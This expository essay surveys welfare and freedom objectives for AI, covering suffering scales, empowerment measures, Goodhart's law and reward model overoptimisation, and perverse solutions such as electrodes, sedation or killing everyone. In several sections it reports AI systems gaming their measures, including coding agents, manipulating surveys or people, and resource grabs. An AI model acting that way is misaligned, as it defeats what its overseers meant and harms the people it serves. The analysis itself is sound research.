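Popper thought that moral demands are clearer when they name an evil to remove. He was partly right, because it is usually easier to tell that someone is in pain than that they are flourishing. People in pain cry out, limp and ask for painkillers, and Kaiser and Oswald's respondents left jobs and partners that made them miserable. With the U-index, researchers can also measure how much of the time people feel bad without knowing how bad they feel.

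The evidence that people use these scales evenly is weakest for extreme suffering, where a negative utilitarian most needs it. Nobody in the pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues rated their life at 0 or 1, so it contains no direct reports from people that badly off. In Kaiser and Oswald's German and Australian data, most answers lie between 7 and 10, and they are most confident of a roughly straight line in that range. People in extreme pain rarely fill in questionnaires, and those who have never felt it have to guess what the bottom of the scale is like.

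But nobody in the pilot chose 10 either, and the reader who changed his mind after therapy had misjudged the top of the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the unevenness varied from person to person, with no sign that everyone distorts the bottom in the same way. None of these studies directly compares measuring suffering with measuring happiness, so any conclusion is tentative. The evidence fits the view that both extremes are hard to measure, and that moderate suffering is no harder to measure than moderate happiness.

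Measurement is still harder for negative objectives than for positive ones. When the objective is average life satisfaction, most of the total comes from people who score between 5 and 9, where the data are best. But if an hour of excruciating pain counts as much as 500 hours of annoying pain, most of the total comes from the worst few hours in the population, which surveys hardly ever record.

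## Defining and measuring freedom

A person's freedom includes things she could do but never does, so we can't measure it just by asking how she feels. If a woman has spent her whole life in one village, we can't tell from a record of her days whether she was free to leave. To measure freedom, we have to estimate what would have happened if people had chosen differently, and decide which obstacles make someone unfree.

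### Berlin's two concepts

The distinction between negative freedom (from interference) and positive freedom (to direct one's own life) is best known from Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). A gambling addict may have plenty of negative freedom but little positive freedom, because he has little control over his gambling. Berlin worried more about abuses of positive freedom, because a ruler can claim to know what people's "true" selves want and then force them to do it in the name of their own freedom.

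Each concept allows an objective of either kind:

| Concept | Negative objective | Positive objective |
|---|---|---|
| Negative freedom | Reduce interference | Add options that nobody blocks |
| Positive freedom | Reduce domination | Add self-direction |

Domination means being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose kind owner never gives him an order is still dominated, even though his owner doesn't interfere with him. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea, treats the absence of domination as a third kind of freedom, but it fits here because a dominated person is not her own master.

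In each row, one objective can be met without the other. A castaway alone on an island suffers no interference but has hardly any options. Freeing a slave ends his domination, but it doesn't teach him to read or manage money. Both negative objectives also share the problem that Smart found in minimising suffering, because an empty world, where nobody interferes with or dominates anyone, would fully meet them.

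Berlin later corrected his definition. In the lecture, he had described unfreedom as other people preventing someone from doing what she wants. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he pointed out that if freedom is the absence of frustrated desire, removing a desire increases freedom as effectively as satisfying it. Suppose a prisoner wants to do ten things and his guards prevent eight of them. The guards could let him do the eight, or they could persuade him to stop wanting to. Berlin accepted that persuasion might make the prisoner happier, but not that it would make him free. He concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not she wants to take them.

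Berlin doubted that anyone could count a person's possible actions exactly, because they are not separate objects like apples. He thought that the extent of her freedom also depends on how easy each action is, how much it matters in her life, and how far other people have deliberately enabled or prevented it.

### Counting options

The simplest measure ignores everything on Berlin's list except the number of possibilities. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three plausible axioms lead to it. They compare menus of options by how much freedom of choice each menu gives:

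- Any two menus with only one option give equal freedom.
- A menu with two different options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- If we add the same new option to two menus, their ranking stays the same.

Together with transitivity, these axioms imply that we must rank menus by the number of options they contain. Suppose one menu contains a train and a car, and another contains a bus and a footpath. The train alone offers as much freedom as the footpath alone, so adding the car to each makes train and car equal to footpath and car. The car alone is equal to the bus alone, so adding the footpath to each makes footpath and car equal to footpath and bus. The two original menus are therefore equal. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. By the second axiom, train and car offer more freedom than the train alone, and adding the same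 further options to both menus shows that one more option always increases freedom.

A menu of three nearly identical cars ranks above a menu of a train and a footpath because it has three options rather than two, although most people would say that the second menu gives more choice. Pattanaik and Xu noticed this kind of problem themselves. The third axiom causes it. A menu with only a red car ranks equal to one with only a train, so the two must stay equal when a blue car is added to both, even though the blue car adds almost nothing to the first and quite a lot to the second.

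One fix is to group similar options and count the groups, so the cars score one and the train and footpath together score two. Somebody then has to decide which options are similar. This is easy for cars of different colours, but harder for a bicycle, an electric bicycle, a moped and a motorcycle, because each is similar to the next, but the motorcycle is very different from the bicycle.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that if we only count options, three terrible ones give as much freedom as three excellent ones. He thought that a measure of freedom must account for what people have reason to prefer. But if it uses only people's existing preferences, prison guards can raise a prisoner's score by teaching him to like his cell. Some economists have instead proposed counting the options that a reasonable person might choose, which avoids this problem but requires deciding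 who is reasonable.

### Capabilities and their weights

Sen asks what people are able to do and be. He calls achievements such as being well nourished or taking part in public life *functionings*, and a person's *capability* is the set of combinations of functionings that she could achieve. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but their capabilities differ because the person fasting could have eaten.

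The capability approach counts obstacles to freedom other than interference. A bicycle gives most people the capability to get around, but it does little for someone who can't use her legs, even if nobody stops her from riding it. An objective that counted bicycles or money would miss this difference in capability.

To turn capabilities into one number, someone has to list and weight them. Suppose one plan raises the share of people who can reach a doctor by 30 percentage points, and another raises the share who can read by 20. If access to a doctor has weight w and reading has weight 1 − w, the first plan scores 30w and the second 20(1 − w), so the first scores higher only if w is above 0.4. Sen left such weights to public discussion and refused to draw up a fixed list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten central capabilities, but she doesn't allow a surplus of one to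 make up for a lack of another.

Scoring each capability separately can also overstate what someone can do. If a pensioner can afford heating or enough food but not both, a survey with a separate question about each may record that she can have both. An accurate measure has to record which capabilities people can have together, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as capabilities are added. The United Nations' Human Development Index avoids this problem by measuring average achievements in health, education and income, with equal weights. This makes it practical, but it doesn't show whether people had alternatives, which is the difference between fasting and starving.

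### Asking people how free they feel

A measure of how free people feel needs no list, because people do the weighing themselves. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using such a measure as the only objective for every superintelligent AI. The post defines freedom as the extent to which people can exercise their values, and conjectures that the feeling of freedom sums up all those values, including ones people couldn't name. Each person would have a score from 0 to 1, and the AI would try to maximise the total, subject to restrictions such as always answering truthfully and never harming anyone to raise the score.

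"Negative and Positive Welfare Objectives" acknowledges several faults in its proposal. An AI might find it easier to persuade people that they are free than to free them, or it might use drugs or brain implants. It might also manipulate the vote that collects the scores. The paper partly answers this by saying that people could ask the AI whether it had drugged them, and it would have to admit it. But people who feel perfectly free have little reason to ask. The scores would also have the usual problems of self-report scales, and a commenter suspected that many people would really be reporting how satisfied they are.

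The proposal is also open to Berlin's warning that people can be made to feel free by removing their desires. The author has no wish to rob a neighbour, and so doesn't feel less free for being forbidden to. If an AI persuades people not to want to travel and then closes the border, they won't feel less free either.

Adding up the scores causes further trouble. A plain sum rewards population growth, so the author suggests adjusting it in proportion to the number of people, and then notices that the AI would encourage births only when it expected the child to score above average. The mean and the median are alternatives, but the author worries that an AI might let someone with a low score die of a curable disease. Suppose a patient at 0.2 lives among four people at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and a cure would raise her to 0.5:

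| Outcome for the patient | Sum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays ill | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| The AI cures her | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| She dies | 2.7 | 0.675 | 0.65 |

Her death gives the best mean and the best median. The adjusted sum doesn't help, because dividing the total by population growth gives the same ranking as the mean. The rule against harming people would forbid the AI from killing her, but it might not require the AI to treat her.

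### Empowerment

Computer scientists have a measure that requires no questions at all. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the greatest influence that an agent's actions can have on later states of the world:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later state)

Here I is mutual information, the amount an observer could learn about the actions by seeing the later state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so eight reachable states give 3 bits and two give 1.

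Eight buttons that all open the same door give 0 bits, because only one result is possible. Unreliable buttons also give fewer bits. If each of two buttons does what its label says 90 per cent of the time and what the other button's label says the rest of the time, the pair gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

This improves on counting buttons, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three cars. If the model of the world includes their colours, the cars lead to three different states and give 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for the train and footpath. The modeller can leave out colour, but that again requires deciding which differences matter.

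A big attraction of empowerment is that an assistant can increase it without knowing what its user wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested this in a small grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. One assistant inferred her destination from her movements. When it considered two possible destinations and one was correct, she always arrived, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither was correct, she arrived only 55 per cent of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on her true destination. With an assistant that increased her empowerment, she always arrived, but took 4.8 steps on average.

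Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot program that could override their controls. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so they gave the copilot a bonus for a rough substitute, the variation in the lander's final position across ten random continuations. Participants landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one that lacked the bonus. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented people from landing.

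*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. The assistant learned to complete only what it could confidently predict the programmer would type next and to leave the real decisions to her. In a double-blind study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an ordinary one. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per user, and users accepted 8.1 per cent of them. The ordinary assistant made 333, and users accepted 6.2 per cent. On average, each user therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the empowering assistant and 21 from the other. It is encouraging that most people preferred the assistant that did less of their work, but the study is small and doesn't show that they had more options afterwards.

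### Influence over the wrong things

The hovering lander illustrates a distinction in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) between potential empowerment, the influence an agent could have from its present position, and effective empowerment, the influence it has under the policy it follows. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to a peak where many trails begin and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment uses the trails.

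Ji and colleagues also prove that in a world with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward if all directions of reward are equally likely. Without that condition, a highly empowered state may not help at all with the actual reward, and in a continuous world the help can be arbitrarily small. Human wants are not spread evenly in all directions. People care far more about food than about the exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach, so the guarantee doesn't cover the people an assistant would serve.

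Suppose a hospital can give a patient one of two bedside panels. One sets her lamp to any of 256 colours, which gives her 8 bits of empowerment. The other lets her call a nurse, open the window, turn down the heating or phone her daughter, which gives her 2 bits. If those four things are all she could want, the second panel is far more useful, but an assistant maximising her empowerment would choose the first. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of gap can be arbitrarily large.

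Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a measure of how much an observer could learn about someone's goal from what happens. Suppose an electrician crosses the panel's wires so that every button does the wrong thing, and the nurse button, for example, opens the window. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out what the patient wanted, so the measure stays the same even though the patient never gets it. Even in random simulated worlds that exclude both faults, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. They conclude that only a measure of whether people attain their goals can guarantee that they do.

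### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a measure and cite Sen's approach as an inspiration. They start with a wide set of goals that a person might have. For each goal, C is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced if it would take a long time. Her power is

power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

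A person who can reach whichever of k goals she chooses with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. In general, her power is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over goals, where the probability of reaching each goal is raised to an exponent. The exponent can be any number above 1, though the suggested value is 2, and it makes reliable options count for more. With an exponent of 2, a choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, gives four goals, each reachable with a probability of one half. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is 0 bits.

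They derive the general form of this measure from axioms, including one close to Pattanaik and Xu's third. Unlike a simple count of options, it depends on how reliably people can choose the one they want. Suppose a user picks the option she wants about 60 per cent of the time from a menu of six, and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Six options then give her about 1.1 bits in one of Heitzig and Potham's models, while either 2 or 20 options would give her less than 0.7. An assistant maximising plain empowerment would instead offer her as many options as it could.

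The measure still depends heavily on which goals are in the set. If "the lamp is turquoise" and 255 similar wishes count as separate goals, the lamp panel again scores highest. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to avoid guessing what a particular person wants, and they hope to derive the set from general data about human goals. Whoever chooses the set then decides what matters, much as someone weighting Sen's capabilities does.

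The experimental evidence so far is slight. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective on a robot in a small grid, where a locked door separated one simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where she wanted to go. Because the grid contained only one person, the experiment couldn't show how a robot with this objective would treat people who compete with each other.

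### When people's freedoms conflict

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham minimise a sum that amounts to total disempowerment:

disempowerment = sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, so the total, where lower is better, is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses her last choice, her term alone becomes 1, and no gain to the other person can make up for it. This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the total is 1.5, and taking away one person's last choice lowers it if the other two rise above 2 bits. Protecting one person's last choice from gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

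Although power has no upper limit, this objective is negative, with a best value of zero. If the sum covers only living people, an empty world again scores best. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed set of people and admit that population ethics problems are likely to arise in larger settings.

Most assistants serve one user, and their objectives leave out everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. They tested the effect in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

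| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it wouldn't help the user. The two assistants differed most when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and stopped them. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. If they are right, the bystander was safer with the empowering assistant because of a modelling assumption, and changing it might remove the protection.

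They also tried an objective that added the user's and bystander's empowerment with equal weight. Among 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. We should expect this when two people need the same corridor or meeting room. *Freedom Is All We Need* expresses the hope that a clever enough AI could satisfy 70 per cent of each person's values, then 75, then 80, but some conflicts allow no compromise that partly satisfies both people.

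Freedom can also conflict with the reduction of suffering. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to give someone a dangerous tool only if it estimates that she most probably won't harm herself. But the harm matters only because it reduces her later power. Their objective would give no weight to pain that left all her options intact, unless being free of pain were one of the listed goals.

A town deciding whether a bar may stay open until three in the morning faces both conflicts. Suppose 200 customers would gain somewhere to go, and 20 neighbours would lose the option of a quiet night and suffer from lack of sleep. If each option counts as 1, freedom rises by 180. If each neighbour suffers 3 units, suffering rises by 60. If the town maximises freedom minus w times suffering, the bar stays open when w is below 3. If freedom has absolute priority, the bar stays open however much the neighbours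 suffer. If reducing suffering has absolute priority, the bar closes even when only one neighbour would be mildly tired, unless the customers would suffer from its closing.

The town also has to decide how to count lost sleep. This calculation counts it twice, as a lost option and as suffering. If the town counts it only as suffering, freedom rises by 200 and the bar stays open for any w below about 3.3. If the town measures freedom only by state interference, closing the bar reduces freedom and the noise doesn't affect it.

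## What an optimiser does with a welfare measure

Every measure of welfare or freedom described so far is a proxy, and researchers designed most of them to describe people's lives rather than to steer them. A life satisfaction survey may be fairly accurate while the government ignores it, but can become less accurate once the government starts funding whatever raises the score. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

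That sentence describes a result without giving a cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: noise, extreme values, causal mistakes and deliberate gaming. They often occur together but need different precautions.

### Four ways to lose the target

Suppose a health ministry funds 500 clinics according to their patients' average life satisfaction. The clinic with the highest average probably gives good care, but it was probably also lucky that its patients answered on a good day. Choosing the top score selects for both quality and luck. If both follow bell curves and vary equally between clinics, about half of the top clinic's lead over the average is luck. Any imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since the ministry can estimate the effect of luck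 and discount the scores. If luck plays an equal part everywhere, discounting doesn't change the ranking, so the top clinic is still the best choice, although its score overstates how good it is.

Failures at extreme values are harder to foresee. At ordinary doses of a painkiller, patients in less pain also sleep better and see more of their friends, so a pain score tracks their welfare. At much higher doses, the score keeps improving, but only because the patients are barely conscious. Data from ordinary doses don't show this. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such cases, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point, from cases where it was always more complicated than the model but the difference was too small to notice.

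Causal mistakes happen when someone changes the proxy directly without changing the target. If satisfied patients tend to attend clinics with gardens, the ministry might count gardens to save money on surveys. It then plants gardens at every clinic and finds that patients are no happier, because the clinics that already had gardens were in richer towns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to score a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

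Unlike these failures, gaming requires someone to cheat. A clinic manager whose budget depends on the survey can discharge the most miserable patients the week before it. Economists call a reward that backfires like this a cobra effect, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A trained program can also game its measure if it ends up pursuing something other than what its designers wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their own measure, and warned that its findings might not hold once models could. Coding agents have since manipulated their own measures.

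### When large errors are common

How much damage errors do depends on how often very large ones occur. A simple model has

measured score = true value + error

Errors are light-tailed if large ones quickly become very rare, as with human height, and heavy-tailed if huge ones stay fairly common, as with wealth. Suppose each extra 10 points of true value makes a plan a thousand times rarer, so that only one plan in 10²⁴ is truly worth 80. Suppose also that one plan in 100 has an error of at least 10, and that doubling the size of an error makes it only four times rarer. Then one plan in 6,400 has an error of at least 80. An optimiser that searches until it finds a plan that scores 80 has almost certainly found one with a large error, not one truly worth 80.

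*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates roughly how selective an optimiser can be before a measure stops being useful. If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the true value and its errors follow a bell curve, it stays useful until we select about the top one in 50 billion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is the top 49 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Correlations in welfare research rarely get near these figures. The two country rankings from the Global Flourishing Study, for instance, had a correlation of only 0.59.

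Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, extreme selection brings the expected true value back to that of an average plan. Extreme selection is then counterproductive compared with moderate selection, but no worse on average than choosing at random. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, the expected true value keeps rising for as long as there are better plans to find.

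Selection can do much worse than chance when the errors depend on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case where the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest, and show that raising the required score drives the true value to its minimum. Something similar would happen if the cruellest care homes were the ones where staff filled in the residents' surveys. In their example, the true value can fall faster when large errors are rarer. If doubling an error makes it eight times rarer, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter. If doubling an error makes it sixteen times rarer, the expected true value falls to an eighth.

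Even when a measure's errors have light tails, choosing the plans with the highest scores can fail to find good ones. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a measure is exact for very good and very bad plans, but has bell-shaped errors for mediocre plans, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Plans with a true value of 6 are so rare that nearly every plan that scores 6 is a mediocre one with a large positive error.

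Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model leaves 99.9 per cent of its answers unchanged and replaces the rest with one that the reward model mistakenly scores at one million. The penalty is small because so few answers have changed, but the average score rises by 1,000. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this particular failure in two small open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that too much optimisation made answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in its reward models depended on the quality of the answers. The reward models behind the systems of 2026 may behave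 differently from those in these experiments. The theorems still hold, but applying them to a welfare measure requires knowing how its errors are distributed, which is hardest to find out at the extremes.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail by leaving out part of what matters, even if it is accurate about the rest. Suppose a care home has ten units of staff time to divide between pain relief, *a*, and keeping residents company, *b*. True welfare is √a + √b, so each extra unit of time spent on either adds less welfare than the one before. The managers measure only *a*.

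| Pain relief | Company | Measured score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If the home starts in the top row, the measured score and true welfare rise together at first. An inspector who came halfway through would conclude that the measure works well. True welfare then falls while the score keeps rising, and the residents end up worse off than when they started.

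Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the things people care about compete for limited resources and that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. If the optimiser then settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any companionship remained, the optimiser could score higher by moving a little staff time from companionship to pain relief, so the state would not be final.

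Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum sometimes does limited harm. In the care home, welfare only falls from 4.00 to 3.16. Losses can be unlimited only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose *b* is the residents' sleep, which can fall below zero as sleep debt, and an attribute at level *x* contributes 1 − 2⁻ˣ to welfare. Splitting the ten units evenly gives welfare of 1.94. If *b* can fall to −5, which frees five more units for *a*, welfare falls to −30. If *b* can fall to −10, welfare falls to −1,022. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition, roughly that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or very bad. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such incomplete proxy makes welfare as low as we like.

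This is a proof about a model, and whether human welfare fits the model is a matter of judgement. It seems to fit well in one respect, because people who choose a proxy will usually omit what they find hard to measure, and that is often what they care about most. In the paper's example, a designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but leaves the last two out of the proxy. Well-being is the hardest of the four to measure.

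Including too much in a welfare measure can be as bad as including too little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can ruin an objective that has the right ends. Suppose a therapy program earns 100 points when a patient recovers and 2 points for each weekly session, because sessions usually lead to recovery. After one patient recovers, another cannot recover for 100 weeks. Curing patients earns an average of 1 point a week, while keeping one patient in therapy forever earns 2, so the program scores highest if nobody recovers.

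The obvious answer is to write a better objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to specify. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is what an agent achieves by acting without any knowledge, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower is what a supremely capable agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary score, such as one that an untrained network assigns to camera images, for which it might rearrange the whole world. To stay above the threshold, the designer must supply

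information about people's values ≥ D ÷ p

where p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a trillion, the designer needs at least 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far higher.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Someone who knows that torture is bad in London doesn't need to be told separately that it is bad in Paris. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that this barely helps, because a group may be as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. But their argument assumes that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. A group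 as broad as "the patients are alive and comfortable" must be easier to reach than one exact history of the world. The theorem is sound, but Marklund and colleagues only argue, and do not prove, that nobody could specify a safe objective for a real, very capable agent. They also prove that milder optimisation of a crude objective can do some good, which fits the first two rows of the care home table.

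### "Make us happy" and "end suffering"

When an optimiser is very powerful, the omitted-attribute result takes the form of perverse instantiation. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists some well-known cases, including two from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent grins, and an AI told to make us happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. If happiness means pleasant experience, the electrodes do make us very happy, but we lose everything that the objective leaves out.

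"End suffering" invites similar solutions:

| What the objective counts | Cheap way to increase happiness | Cheap way to reduce suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Electrodes in pleasure centres | Permanent sedation |
| Reports | Writing glowing answers on people's behalf | Making it hard to complain |
| People | Adding many who are barely happy | Leaving fewer who can suffer |

Missing answers affect the two objectives differently. If a care home resident doesn't answer the survey, she adds nothing to total reported happiness or total reported suffering, which is the best possible result only for the second objective. Someone who maximises reported happiness therefore gains by inventing answers, while someone who minimises reported suffering gains by losing them. The outcomes in the right-hand column are also usually easier to bring about. Ending lives is easier than improving them, and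 any hospital can sedate a patient today, whereas nobody knows how to keep one in bliss for decades. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an optimiser of modest power is more dangerous with a carelessly worded negative objective than with a carelessly worded positive one.

A positive objective can still lead to an empty world. In an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, an AI makes all people happy by killing everyone, because with no people left, no one is unhappy. The problem comes from the word "all", so a richer idea of welfare doesn't remove it. Aliman and Kester suggest replacing happiness with a broader concept, such as one that includes relationships, meaning and achievement. The electrodes would do badly on most of these, but Aliman and Kester point out that an AI told to make all people flourish could still secretly kill those who don't.

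Another response is to forbid each bad solution as someone thinks of it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains why he expects this to fail. In 2001, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then act to produce more of it. Soares argues that the easiest way to do this is to build huge numbers of tiny animated dolls. If the designer insists on real humans, the AI can drug them, and if the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate their brains directly. Each rule blocks one solution, but the AI is still maximising the same measure and moves to the next easiest solution. Hibbard later accepted that his proposal had this flaw.

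All these stories show that a wording permits a terrible solution, but not that any real system would find it or be able to carry it out. Soares does mention one real, harmless case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines, which none of the designers had thought possible.

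### Floors and ceilings

An optimiser can finish a negative objective, whereas a total of happiness has no natural stopping point. The stories leave out this advantage. Suppose residents of the care home are in pain only if pain relief gets fewer than four units of staff time. If *a* is the number of units spent on pain relief, suffering is 4 − *a* when *a* is below 4, and zero otherwise. Once pain relief has four units, the optimiser has nothing more to gain. If it leaves the other six units for company, true welfare is 4.45, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply, because the score stops rising.

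However, the floor removes the reason to take time away from company without adding a reason to leave that time alone. Putting all ten units into pain relief also brings suffering to zero, so an optimiser that counts only suffering ranks a true welfare of 4.45 and one of 3.16 equally.

Uncertainty weakens the floor further. Suppose each unit of pain relief halves the chance that someone is still in pain. The chance is about 6 per cent after four units and 0.1 per cent after ten, and it never reaches zero. An optimiser that minimises expected suffering now gains from every extra unit, so the theorem applies again and the optimiser allocates nothing to company. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives his version of this argument, in which an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by becoming slightly more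 certain that there are ten than by stopping.

Within such a model, this is simple arithmetic. The further claim that a real AI would take over the world's resources to keep checking has been argued for but not demonstrated. It holds only if nothing else in the objective counts against checking and the AI never treats a tiny probability as zero.

The floor also limits the damage from errors. Measured suffering can't fall below zero, so no error can make a plan look better than perfect. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the runaway scores they describe. An unlimited total of happiness lacks this protection, so a single plan with an absurdly high estimate can outscore everything else. But a floor doesn't limit how many bad plans look perfect. Suppose an optimiser considers a million plans, of which 10 end the suffering and 1,000 merely break the equipment that detects it.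 All 1,010 score zero, and an optimiser that picks one of them at random has a 99 per cent chance of breaking the equipment.

This protection comes from the limit and has little to do with the minus sign. A positive objective such as "the share of residents who are satisfied" cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has much the same benefits. But adding an artificial limit can make an optimiser insensitive to extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with capped rewards, which has no incentive to pursue enormous gains or avoid enormous losses. If the designer of a negative objective capped the measured badness of agony in the same way, the optimiser would not distinguish between the worst cases, which worry negative utilitarians most.

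### Would a clever system know what we meant?

Some people think the stories about electrodes are incoherent. Hibbard asked how an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore (2014) develops this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. An AI that intelligent would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches cut short. Suppose its programmers tell it that putting everyone on a dopamine drip is plainly not what they meant, and that a design error must have led it to this plan. The story works only if the AI replies "I don't care". Loosemore argues that no coherent intelligence could reply this way, because it would be treating its conclusions as certain while knowing that they can be wrong.

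*Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's reply that the AI does know what we meant, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant. Soares compares this with contraception. People can understand that sex is pleasant because pleasure led their ancestors to reproduce, without adopting reproduction as their own goal or concluding that contraceptives are wrong.

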